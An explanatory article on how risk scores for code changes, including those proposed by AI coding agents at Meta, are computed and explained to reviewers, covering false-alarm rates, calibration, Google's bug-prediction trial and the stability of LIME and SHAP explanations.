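# Explaining automated risk scores to people who review AI-proposed changes

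## What a risk score tells a reviewer and what it means to explain one

A risk score for a code change is a number or label that estimates how likely the change is to cause harm once it is running in a product. Companies use these scores alongside code review, an older safeguard in which a second engineer reads a proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. AI coding tools now produce changes faster than people can read them, so companies increasingly use scores to decide which changes a person should review and, more recently, which can go without review. The reviewer then needs an explanation of where the score came from and how far to trust it.

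Meta has published some of the clearest figures on the pressure on reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change landed by a human grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in significant lines of code. Changes per developer per month rose 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. If both growth figures cover the same changes, each developer now sends out about three times as many lines. Evidence from other companies is weaker. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

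### From submission to landing

RACER is an AI agent that Meta's engineers use for routine jobs such as deleting dead code. It edits an isolated copy of the code, runs checks and submits the change for review as a diff, Meta's term for what GitHub calls a pull request. The reviewer sees the diff as a series of hunks, which are contiguous blocks of edited lines, and leaves comments that the agent answers with a new version. Once the reviewer accepts the change, it lands, or merges into the shared codebase. It then goes out to users in stages while engineers watch the logs. If it causes a serious failure in production, Meta records an incident, and engineers can revert (undo) the change. When Adams and colleagues wrote, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

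Just-in-time defect prediction estimates, when a change is submitted, whether it will introduce a defect. Meta's model for this is the Diff Risk Score (DRS), which estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for its risk tools. A reviewer is most likely to see a score used as a warning, a way to order the queue, or a gate.

The warning is the mildest of these. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a review page that marks the riskiest 5% of changes, highlights suspect snippets and adds an extra reviewer. If the person who wrote the change tries to land it anyway, a dialog box appears, and they can proceed by giving a reason.

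A score used to order the review queue determines what people read first. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests from AI agents and predicted which would take the most reviewing, using only facts available at submission, such as patch size and file types. The top 20% by score included 69% of the high-effort pull requests. But the score predicts review effort rather than harm, so a two-line edit that could take down a service may rank below a harmless change that draws forty comments.

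Gating means holding back changes on one side of a score threshold until they meet some condition. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a gate at Meta that stops the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends and the riskiest 50% in peak periods such as Black Friday. Whoever wrote a stopped change can rework it, wait, or ask a manager for an exception. Gates can also let changes skip human review, as some low-scoring RACER changes now do. Wrongly blocking a harmless change can delay it by a weekend, but wrongly skipping review lets a harmful change land without a person having read it.

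### Why most warnings are false

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the incident rate at about two in every thousand changes. Suppose developers submit 100,000 changes, of which 200 would cause incidents. Suppose also that a model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 40% of the incidents, which is close to DRS's performance.

| | Causes an incident | Causes none | Total |
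|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 89,880 | 90,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The capture rate is the share of all incident-causing changes that fall among those flagged. It means little without the share of changes flagged, so the full result here is 40% of incident-causing changes captured with 10% of all changes flagged. Abreu and colleagues compare their models with random gating, where flagging a random tenth of changes would catch a tenth of the incidents on average, or 20 in this case. The model catches 80, four times as many. But 9,920 of the 10,000 changes it flags, or 99.2%, cause no incident. A reviewer who handles ten flagged changes a week would see a harmful one about once every three months.

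These warnings count as false alarms because the changes caused no incident, which is a slightly unfair standard. Some of the 9,920 changes were dangerous but happened not to cause one, and in live use a warning may lead someone to fix the fault before the change lands. Even so, for half its warnings to be right while it still caught 80 incidents, the model could wrongly flag only 80 of the 99,800 harmless changes, fewer than one in a thousand.

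If a model catches the same share of incidents and flags the same share of changes, more of its warnings are correct when the base rate is higher. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of commits (saved sets of edits) at Prime Video cause incidents. At that rate, a model that caught 40% of the commits that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all commits would be right in one warning out of five. Prime Video's own model did much better on held-out data from 2024, where 92.6% of its flags were right, but the team had not yet run it alongside live deployments.

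People tend to ignore warnings with this kind of record. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments in which 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct, depending on the group. When half or fewer were correct and participants could not check them, most participants did not respond to many of them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Letting participants check alarms against the raw data sharply reduced the effect, even when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload altered the result. The least reliable alarm was still about twelve times as reliable as the warnings in the table.

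A reviewer who sees only "high risk" is in almost the same position as the people who could not check. The reviewer can read the code, but the label doesn't indicate where in 2,000 lines to look or what to look for.

Ignoring the label can still be a mistake. Say a closer look takes 20 minutes and catches half of the faults present. On average, that look saves time if an incident would take up more than about 83 hours of work for a flagged change, or 500 hours for an unflagged one. But the reviewer spends the minutes and the company as a whole benefits, so a reviewer going by personal experience will mostly remember the wasted minutes.

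### What there is to explain

"Explaining the score" can mean answering any of five questions:

- What does the score measure?
- Why did this change get it?
- Where in the change should the reviewer look?
- What would lower it?
- How often has it been right?

The answers call for different techniques. *Questioning the AI* (2020) collected the questions users ask about AI products. It found that people mostly wanted to know why after a result surprised them, and that they often meant "why not the result I expected?" Informants who worked on text models complained that highlighted keywords could not explain an error. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) points out that someone who wants a different result needs to know the smallest practical change that would produce it.

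The explanations on Meta's review page vary in usefulness. In an example that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the panel shows that the test plan is two characters long, recommends smaller changes and a second reviewer, and lists past incidents involving the same files. It also includes the explanation that the language model "predicts high risk based on diff content", which only restates the score. An author can act on the comment about the test plan, but this may not make the code safer, because the author could pad the plan without fixing the fault.

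What the score measures sounds like the easy question, but a lot of misreading starts there. A change at the 95th percentile of risk does not have a 95% chance of causing an incident; in the table, the average flagged change has a 0.8% chance. Calibration is the agreement between a stated probability and how often the event happens. If a model gives a hundred changes a probability of 0.8, about eighty should turn out defective. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, measured it by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gaps:

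ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |observed defect rate in bin b − average predicted probability in bin b|

Here nᵦ is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. On two open-source projects, a neural network called DeepJIT was off by 35% and 33% on average. CodeBERT4JIT, built on a language model for code, was off by 12% and 8%. A logistic regression that relies on the number of added lines had the lowest errors, 9% and 3%. Rescaling the outputs afterwards helped the worst models most and barely changed the regression's results.

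A well-calibrated score is not necessarily useful. In the example above, a model that gave every change a probability of 0.002 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish riskier changes from safer ones.

### Five means of explanation

The most direct way to explain a score is to use a model whose inputs and weights a person can follow, such as a short rule list or a small regression. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so the calculation itself explains the score. Meta's engineers started with nearly 100 candidate inputs and kept about a dozen. Abreu and colleagues write that they favoured inputs developers could understand and act on, while accepting that this might reduce accuracy somewhat. The weights don't establish causes, although Liu and colleagues call such a regression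 "a simple causal model". For example, a weight on the author's inexperience shows how that input affects the score, but not that a different author would have prevented the incident.

When nobody can read a model directly, a separate step can produce a post-hoc explanation of its score. One kind, feature attribution, divides the score among the inputs. Dao and colleagues used SHAP, a common attribution method, and found that lines added, description length and total lines changed accounted for most of their model's predictions. A second kind highlights the lines or hunks of code that seem to have mattered most. Liu and colleagues select these using attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that govern how much it draws on each piece of its input.

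Written reasons are sentences that a language model produces about the change or the score. In 2025 Meta planned to show more of them, so that engineers could reduce the risk or correct the model. Liu and colleagues chose not to use them in their highlighting tool, because the text might contain invented facts.

A track record shows how earlier warnings, or earlier changes from the same source, turned out, without explaining how the model works. At Meta, each of RACER's stored task instructions must go 60 days without an incident, among other conditions, before its changes can skip human review. Some experimental evidence supports showing people results. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products with the help of an alarm system. Telling the students after each decision whether they had been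 right made them rely more on a good system and perform better, but it did not stop them from following a poor system that was less accurate than they were. The students also got feedback immediately, on a task where half the products were faulty, whereas a code reviewer may have to wait weeks to see whether a change causes an incident, and changes almost never do.

Post-hoc explanations raise the problem of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to sound right, but its explanations may not describe how the model reached its decision. The paper suggests that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because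 a person acts on it with confidence. Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the indirect tests they use can reach different conclusions across tasks and models. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their highlights are faithful, and instead test whether they mark the code that caused the outage. That test is arguably more useful to a reviewer, but it doesn't show why the model gave the score.

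### Four kinds of cost

Papers in this field often call a method "cheap" or "lightweight". These words can refer to different things, including the work of building features, the inputs a model needs. Somebody has to define the features, collect them and keep them available at the moment of submission. A language model that reads the change itself avoids most of this work. Prime Video avoids it by taking every feature from the change alone, partly because its services turn over so fast that historical data becomes outdated.

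The amount of computation per change shows the opposite pattern. A regression needs one short multiplication, while Liu and colleagues run a language model with 70 billion parameters on each change. Their highlights add little computation because the model already produces attention weights.

Delay is the time a change spends waiting for the score, for the extra reviewer, or for a gate to open on Monday morning.

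Computing budgets rarely include the time reviewers spend reading. If each warning in the example came with an explanation that took one minute to read, reviewers would spend 167 hours reading explanations for the 10,000 warnings, or about two hours for every harmful change among them. Meta's engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day, so reviewers there would spend that much time every few days.

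### Trust and appropriate reliance

An explanation can make reviewers happier with a score without improving their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, and reliance as behaviour, which they can observe. Neither shows whether the person was right to follow the score. Appropriate reliance means following a score when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following a wrong score, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separately counts how often people follow correct advice, override correct advice, follow wrong advice and override wrong advice. An explanation that makes people follow all advice more often will raise the counts for following both correct and wrong advice.

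Risk scores fit this scheme awkwardly. A warning that means a 0.8% chance of failure does not predict that the change will fail, so a harmless outcome does not prove the warning wrong. Overreliance is also easiest to miss when a reviewer skims one of the 120 harmful changes that the model did not flag. Agreement with outcomes is a poor measure, because a reviewer who dismisses every warning in the example will be right 99.2% of the time and will let through all 80 of the harmful changes the model flagged. A fair test of an explanation would count how many of those 80 changes it helps reviewers stop, and how many of the 9,920 harmless flagged changes they hold up.

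## Google's trial of bug prediction in code review

In 2011 Google began showing code reviewers a warning on files with a history of bugs. Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) report in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* that they deployed a bug prediction algorithm across the company and found "no identifiable change in developer behavior". This is the first well-documented case of a company showing reviewers a risk signal. The signal was also very easy to explain, so the case is a good test of whether a clear reason is enough to get people to use a score.

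Google's engineers built the tool because, as the company grew, authors and reviewers were less and less likely to know when they were editing a "hot spot", meaning code that repeatedly causes trouble for developers. Lewis and Ou (2011) wrote in *What's the problem?* that half of Google's codebase changed every month. Measures such as file length or the number of dependencies would find hot spots, but they would also flag difficult code that works perfectly well. The engineers instead used the record of past fixes in the bug tracker and the commit log.

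### FixCache and the bug-fix count

Researchers had already built several predictors from repair histories. One of the best known, FixCache, keeps a list of suspect files, fixed at about 10% of all files. A file joins the list if it has recently been modified, has just had a fault, or changed alongside a faulty file. When the list is full, the least recently used file drops off. FixCache's hit rate is the share of bugs that occur in places already on the list. *Bug Prediction*, a survey chapter from Delft University of Technology, puts this rate at 73–95% for whole files and 46–72% for individual methods, the named blocks of code inside a file.

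Those numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is. The listed tenth of the files may be the longest tenth, so a reviewer could have to read far more than a tenth of the code.

A later study by Rahman and colleagues examined FixCache and found that one rule, that files with past faults tend to have more, mattered far more than the others. This led to a much simpler method, which ranks files by their number of bug-fixing commits. Lewis and Ou chose it because it performed almost as well as some algorithms that need a lot of computation, and because they could explain it to anyone.

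Their program collected every change linked to a bug number, then checked in the bug tracker that each number referred to a bug rather than a feature request. It discarded files that no longer existed, counted the fixes for each remaining file, and listed the 10% of files with the most fixes.

Before the company-wide deployment, Lewis and colleagues showed volunteer developers the output of this ranking and of two versions of FixCache. One version favoured newer files and the other favoured older ones, according to Peters (2013), a review also titled *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*. In Boyter (2015), *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm*, an author of Google's original announcement recalls that the simple count "did pretty well in developer reviews at finding bad code".

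That is encouraging, but asking developers whether a list looks right mostly tests whether it matches what they already believe. Developers would rate a list of the files that everyone on the team complains about very highly, but they would learn almost nothing from it.

### What developers asked for

Conversations with Google's developers produced three requirements for a useful predictor, which Peters considers the highlight of the research:

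- **Actionable messages.** A developer should be able to do something about the warning.
- **Obvious reasoning.** Developers want to know why the tool flagged a file, so that they can rule out a false alarm.
- **Bias towards the new.** Files that are causing problems now matter more than files that caused them years ago.

The bug-fix count met the demand for obvious reasoning better than almost any later model could. Lewis and Ou argued that nobody could dispute the count, even if developers disputed the prediction. A sceptical reviewer could open the commit log and count the fixes. The explanation was perfectly faithful, in the sense introduced earlier, because the stated reason was the entire calculation.

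An explanation can accurately report why a file got its risk score and still be a weak reason to suspect a change to that file. Nine past bug fixes make another bug somewhere in the file more likely, but they are poor evidence that the change under review contains one.

The count did badly on the third requirement. When the engineers showed teams their lists, the teams said the lists looked great except for a couple of files that used to be a problem but no longer were. A file that needed twenty fixes in its first year would always keep those twenty in its count, even if it later became reliable.

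### The time-weighted score

Lewis and Ou responded by giving each fix a weight that shrinks with age. PyPI's *bugspots*, an open-source Python version of the algorithm, uses this formula for a file with n bug-fixing commits:

score = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−12tᵢ + 12)), summed over i = 1 to n

Here tᵢ is the time of fix i on a scale from 0, the start of the codebase's history, to 1, the moment the program runs. A fix made at that moment has t = 1, so the exponent is zero and the fix adds 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A fix from halfway through the history has t = 0.5 and adds 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.0025, so about 200 fixes of that age add as much as one new fix.

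Suppose two files are in a ten-year-old codebase. File A had eight bug fixes in the early and middle years and none since. File B has had only two, one a year ago and one six months ago.

| File | When fixed | t | Weight of one fix | Fixes | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 3 | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| A | Year 4 | 0.40 | 0.0007 | 2 | 0.0015 |
| A | Year 5 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 2 | 0.0049 |
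| A | Year 6 | 0.60 | 0.0082 | 2 | 0.0163 |
| B | Year 9 | 0.90 | 0.2315 | 1 | 0.2315 |
| B | Year 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.3543 | 1 | 0.3543 |

File A has a time-weighted score of 0.023 and File B has a score of 0.586, about 25 times as high. The plain count put A ahead by eight to two, so the time weighting reverses the order, as the teams had asked.

Three fixes made today would give a file a score of 1.5, so the score isn't a probability. Lewis and Ou said that it only serves to compare files at one moment, since every file's score falls as the end of the time scale moves forward. How fast scores fall depends on the age of the codebase. A one-year-old fix is worth 0.23 in the ten-year-old codebase above, but only 0.0025 in a codebase that began two years ago.

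The formula is also slightly less clear than the original. The reason for a score still fits in one sentence, "Developers have fixed this file often and recently," but a reviewer can no longer check the score by counting fixes.

The score also rises when a developer fixes a bug, even though the warning seems meant to encourage fixes. Suppose a developer finds and fixes the last remaining bug in File B today. The repair is itself a bug-fixing commit, so it adds 0.5 and raises the score from 0.586 to 1.086. Even if the file has no more bugs, its score stays above 0.586 for most of the next year and is still about 0.52 at the end of it.

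Lewis and Ou considered the objection that a busy file will collect more fixes simply because people edit it more. They tried dividing the fixes by the other commits but found the results unsatisfying. Frequent editing is itself a sign of likely defects, and the division removed that information. Without the division, though, a file under heavy but healthy development can look like a hot spot.

The score also depends on how carefully teams label their work. Boyter points out that some teams record new features as bug fixes, which makes their active code look faulty, while a disorganised team that labels nothing may not appear. Google guarded against the first problem by checking the bug tracker. The open-source version has no such check and looks for commit messages that contain a phrase such as "fixes #12", which could also refer to a feature request.

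### What happened when reviewers saw it

Google's review tool showed the warning on the flagged file whenever a reviewer opened the code. Lewis and Ou hoped reviewers would then spend more time on the file or hand the review to someone more experienced. In 2011 they described the tool as flagging the top 10% of files, but *Bug Prediction* gives the cut-off for the time-weighted version as the top 20 files. The choice of cut-off would have made a large difference to how often reviewers saw a warning.

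Lewis and colleagues compared developers' behaviour before and after the deployment and, according to Peters, found no significant change. They attributed this to the only requirement the score had not met, which was to suggest an action developers could take. The score did give reasons and favour recent problems.

Google later turned the tool off. The engineer Boyter quotes says developers "just didn't find it useful". Some already knew the code was a hot spot and others didn't, but knowing gave neither group a way to improve it. He compares the tool to a compiler that warns that new code is probably buggy without identifying where, then repeats the warning after the programmer has fixed the fault.

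He also mentions that the engineers feared their vague warnings, though easy to compute, would distract developers from more precise ones. Google's developers already received warnings they could act on from tools such as FindBugs, which points to specific suspicious patterns in Java code. A few teams did find the scores useful, as reports that helped them choose which code to restructure. A list of troubled files is more useful to a team planning a month of clean-up work than to a reviewer looking at a single change.

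### Why a clear reason did not help

The trial is strong evidence that an easily computed score with a plain, accurate reason does not change reviewers' behaviour by itself. It is much weaker evidence about what the reason contributed, because there was no second group of reviewers who saw the same warning without a reason. The reason may have had no effect, or it may have kept annoyed developers from complaining sooner.

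The researchers' diagnosis was that the warning was not actionable. Developers had asked for actionable messages before the deployment, so this was not an excuse found afterwards. But nobody tested the same score with better advice attached, and reviewers could already respond by reading more carefully or passing the review on. Both took the reviewer time, and the tool made neither easier. Paraspatki and colleagues later tested risk warnings at Meta in a trial that also changed the review workflow.

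Another possible explanation is that Google flagged files rather than changes. A reviewer has to judge an edit, and the score contained no information about it. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would bring up the same warning as rewriting the file's error handling. At the 10% cut-off, warnings would also have been very common. If a change touches five files and each has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged, 41% of such changes will show at least one warning. The real figure could be higher, because files that need many fixes also tend to be edited often. A cut-off of 20 files would produce far fewer warnings across a large codebase, but someone who worked on one of those files every day would still see the same message every day. Laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues showed that people stop responding to alarms like that.

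Authors probably cared more than reviewers that nobody could clear the flag. An author who has just repaired a file wants the warning to go away, and the arithmetic above shows why it wouldn't. A reviewer usually just wants to finish the review. But the same engineers do both jobs, and those who have seen a warning persist after a good repair have a reason to ignore it the next time it appears on a colleague's change.

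The warning may also have had a small effect that the measurements did not detect. If one reviewer in ten read for 30% longer, average reading time on flagged files would rise by only 3%, which ordinary variation between reviews could easily hide. A reviewer might also have spent the same time but looked in better places, which would not change the reading time. When a company deploys a tool everywhere at once, a before-and-after comparison also lacks a group working without the tool during the same months, so other changes at Google could have cancelled out a small effect.

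Coarse measurement might explain why the numbers did not change, but not why developers found the tool frustrating and saw no use for it. If the tool did help, the developers did not notice. That is possible, because the published result concerns behaviour rather than the number of bugs that reached users, and a warning could in principle prevent a few serious bugs without visibly changing average behaviour.

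The choice to flag files seems the most serious of these explanations, because it accounts for several of the others. A score based on a file's repair history can't identify which lines to read, can't distinguish a dangerous edit from a trivial one, and can't improve when an author improves the change. Adding advice to the message would not have fixed this, because the score provided no basis for specific advice.

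The engineer whom Boyter quotes thought the ranking's best near-term uses were automated, such as running the tests for risky files first so that failures show up sooner. A test scheduler needs only a rough ordering, and a wrong guess wastes some computer time. Some years later, the Delft survey looked for bug prediction tools in practical use and found little or no sign of them in industry. It found a handful of projects on GitHub, all derived from the Google study or from Rahman's ranking, and none still maintained.

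## Feature explanations added to defect predictors

Google's developers could check a file's bug-fix count in the commit log. Most defect predictors that researchers built over the following decade were much harder to check. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees, too many for anyone to follow for one change. At first, few researchers worked on explaining these predictions. *Practitioners' Perceptions of the Goals and Visual Explanations of Defect Prediction Models* (Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy, 2021) reviewed 96 defect prediction studies from 2015 to 2020 and found that 91% aimed to predict defects, while only 4% tried to explain individual predictions.

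Around 2020 more researchers began to borrow explanation methods from general machine learning. The main ones, LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, run a trained model on altered inputs to estimate how much each feature (a measurement the model receives) matters. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work with almost any predictor.

### How LIME explains one score

LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one change. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 0.70 to a change that adds 400 lines across 8 files and whose author has landed 20 earlier changes.

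LIME first generates neighbours, which are artificial changes whose features differ slightly from those of the real change. It runs the model on each neighbour, records the score, and gives more weight to neighbours closer to the real change.

| | Lines added | Files touched | Author's earlier changes | Model's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | 400 | 8 | 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
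| A | 300 | 8 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| B | 500 | 8 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| C | 200 | 8 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| D | 600 | 8 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| E | 400 | 4 | 20 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| F | 400 | 12 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| G | 400 | 8 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| H | 400 | 8 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.8 |

The real method randomly alters several features at once and usually creates thousands of neighbours. This example alters one at a time to keep the arithmetic short.

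LIME then looks for the linear formula that minimises

Σ wᵢ × (model's score for row i − formula's score for row i)²

where wᵢ is the weight of row i. Measure each feature as a distance from the real change, in steps of 100 lines, 4 files and 10 earlier changes. The best fit is

score ≈ 0.68 + 0.107 × lines + 0.040 × files − 0.090 × experience

The coefficients serve as the explanation for the score. The number of lines added has the largest effect, followed by the author's experience, which lowers the score, and then the number of files touched. LIME usually presents features as ranges, so a reviewer might see a bar chart with "lines added > 350" at the top.

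The formula is only an approximation. For neighbour C, with 200 lines, it gives 0.46, while the model gives 0.30.

### What SHAP computes

SHAP measures how far each feature moves the score from a baseline. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their values in the actual change. A feature's contribution is how much the score moves when that feature is switched, averaged over every possible order of switching.

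With the number of files kept at 8, the same invented model gives a baseline score of 0.10 to a 100-line change by an author with 200 earlier changes. Raising only the line count to 400 gives 0.30, lowering only the author's earlier changes to 20 gives 0.20, and doing both gives 0.70.

| Order of switching | Lines added | Author's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Lines first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Experience first | 0.50 | 0.10 |
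| Average (SHAP) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two averages add up to 0.60, the gap between 0.10 and 0.70. Seven features can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so practical versions of SHAP avoid trying every order. BreakDown uses a single order, as Rayegan and Menzies (2025) explain in *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity*. If BreakDown switched lines added first, its main reason for this score would be experience, while SHAP's would be lines added.

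### PyExplainer's comparison with LIME

LIME's random neighbours can be changes no developer would write, such as one that adds 5 lines across 12 files. Pornprasit, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this for just-in-time predictors with *PyExplainer*, which finds real past commits that resemble the flagged one and blends them. A blend of a 300-line commit and a 500-line commit might have 350 lines, with the other features blended in the same proportion.

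PyExplainer runs the model on these blends and fits a regression whose inputs include rules taken from small decision trees. It then shows the most important rule that holds for the flagged commit and is associated with a defect. A rule can combine features, as in "more than 100 lines changed and fewer than 2 reviewers". LIME scores each feature separately, so it would miss the combination.

Pornprasit and colleagues tested both methods on 40,798 commits from two open-source projects, OpenStack and Qt. They trained the predictors on the earliest 70% of commits and explained predictions for the rest.

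| Measure | PyExplainer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance of neighbours from the real commit | 492 in both projects | 839 (OpenStack), 1,825 (Qt) |
| Median agreement of the simple model with the predictor (AUC) | 0.99 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Explanations unique to one commit | 100% | 2–31% |
| Later defective commits that fit the explanation (median) | 72–75% | 18–56% |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. PyExplainer scores better on every row, but the measures favour it more than they appear to. Each method's simple model had to reproduce the predictor's output on that method's own neighbours, so the two methods were tested on different data. The last row counts only defective commits, so a rule such as "more than zero lines added" would score well because it would fit nearly all of them, even though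 it would also fit nearly all harmless commits.

The predictors had AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.75 on later commits, so even a perfectly accurate explanation would often give the reasons for a wrong prediction.

The researchers also checked whether acting on an explanation would change the prediction. They moved the feature named in the rule to the safe side of its threshold and ran the predictor again. The prediction flipped from defective to clean for 84% of commits with a random forest, and for 67–69% with a logistic regression. But they changed only the feature's value, not the code, so any fault in a commit would remain. In their demonstration, an OpenStack commit's risk falls from 94% to 28% when a user changes the lines added from 155 to 50, the review revisions from 12 to 14 and the reviewers from three to two, which would leave one fewer person to find a fault.

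### What practitioners said

Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy also surveyed 50 software practitioners, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid $6.40 each. About half were developers and 42% were managers. The respondents rated example charts explaining why a model had flagged a file. LIME did best, with 76% rating its information useful, compared with 50% for a chart that represented both SHAP and BreakDown.

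Some written comments were less favorable. One respondent found LIME easy to understand but called it "too large and too tired to read 10 charts for 10 files". The same person preferred the short if-then rules of another method, Anchor, calling them "Exactly what I need". The researchers had limited the charts to five features for readability, so a full explanation would have been harder to read.

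The survey is decent evidence that people like a simple bar chart. Respondents didn't use the explanations to review any code, and the survey didn't test whether the explanations were correct.

### Do the explanations stay the same?

Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, tested whether a file's explanation stays the same when the predictor changes in ways a reviewer would never notice. They were responding to *An Empirical Study of Model-Agnostic Techniques for Defect Prediction Models*, which had evaluated LIME and BreakDown favourably but in only one set-up. Using the same data, from 32 releases of nine Java projects, they trained pairs of predictors that differed in one respect. For each file that both predictors flagged, they compared the ten most important features.

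| Difference between the two predictors | Features shared, LIME | Features shared, BreakDown |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing of the training data | 6.1 of 10 | 7.1 of 10 |
| Type of model | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Release used for training | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Project used for training | 4.8 | 5.1 |

The predictors had 22 to 27 features, so two random lists of ten would share about four. LIME's lists for predictors trained on different projects overlap barely more than that.

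Shin and colleagues concluded that the methods are too unreliable for practical use, which goes slightly further than this experiment supports. Two models may flag the same file for different reasons, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. The result is still a problem for reviewers, because if retraining the predictor replaces half the reasons given for an unchanged file, a reviewer learns more from those reasons about the predictor than about the file.

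A fairer test of the explanation method is to run it twice on the same prediction and compare the results. *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LIME fails this test. Seven features pointed towards a bug in LIME's first explanation of a file, and eight did in its second. One file can't show how common this is. The paper's remedy is to train the predictor together with a simpler model that explains it, with a penalty when the two diverge. This requires replacing the predictor rather than adding an explanation to it.

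Shin and colleagues also compared explanations with actual bugs. They read the bug reports and fixes for 90 files that a predictor had correctly flagged, and found no explanation that matched the cause. One file had a wrong variable and a wrong condition, but its explanation listed measurements such as the number of commits. They report that an earlier check of predictors for individual changes found the same. This result was almost inevitable, since a model that receives only counts and averages has no information about a wrong variable.

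### Why two explanations of one score disagree

Random sampling is the simplest cause of unstable explanations. In the LIME example, if the random draw had not produced neighbours C and D, the coefficient for lines added would fall from 0.107 to 0.080, and the author's experience, at 0.090, would become the top reason. Such changes are rarer with more neighbours. Pornprasit and colleagues used 2,000 but did not settle how many a stable explanation needs.

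When features are correlated, two equally accurate predictors may split the credit between them differently, and more sampling won't fix this. For example, large changes usually touch many files, so a predictor can detect them by either their size or the number of files. Researchers often remove near-duplicate features before training. Pornprasit and colleagues cut 17 features to 7 this way, but a remaining feature may then stand in for a removed one that the reviewer never sees.

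Explanations can also use different baselines. The SHAP example gave lines added a contribution of 0.35 against a 100-line baseline. For a team whose typical change has 400 lines, the baseline would be 400, so lines added would contribute nothing and the author's inexperience would account for the whole difference from the baseline score. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the change with different things, and a reviewer can't tell which comparison a chart shows if it leaves out the baseline.

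The problem also occurs outside software. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) cites evidence that several methods, including LIME and explanations based on a model's attention weights, rank features differently from one another.

### A reviewer told to "reduce lines added"

At most, this advice means that the model would give a smaller change a lower score. Making the change smaller may not make the code safer, just as padding a test plan may not.

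Suppose the author of the 400-line change splits it into four changes of 100 lines. In the invented model, each scores 0.20, compared with 0.70 for the original, but all 400 lines are still merged. If the scores were accurate probabilities and the four changes failed independently, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Most of the apparent drop in risk therefore comes from dividing it among four scores. Splitting may still help, because people find small changes easier to read, but the explanation isn't evidence of that.

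Some advice from feature explanations is impossible to follow. Peng and Menzies (2021), in *How to Improve AI Tools (by Adding in SE Knowledge)*, found that LIME kept recommending changes that had never occurred in a project's history. Their version, TimeLIME, considers only the five features that changed most between earlier releases. In project records, its recommendations were associated with a larger drop in defects than LIME's, but the files may have improved for other reasons. *Can We Trust the Actionable Guidance from Explainable AI Techniques* (2025) noted that researchers had still not sufficiently investigated whether such guidance can be trusted.

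Defenders of these methods can reply that an unstable explanation may still lead to a useful check. A reviewer who reads "large change, inexperienced author" and spends ten more minutes on the error handling may find a bug, even if another run would have listed the two reasons in the opposite order. On this view, reviewers do best to start with the features that several methods identify.

*XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a code-editor plug-in based on roughly this idea. It merges the outputs of LIME, SHAP and BreakDown into one list, which nearly 90% of participants in a user study preferred to separate lists. However, merging can hide disagreement between the methods as well as resolve it. In the paper's own worked example, the three methods agree on the direction of only two of the five features in the final list. For another feature, two of the three methods found no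 effect. Developers can open the separate explanations and see how consistent each feature is, but a busy reviewer may not do so.

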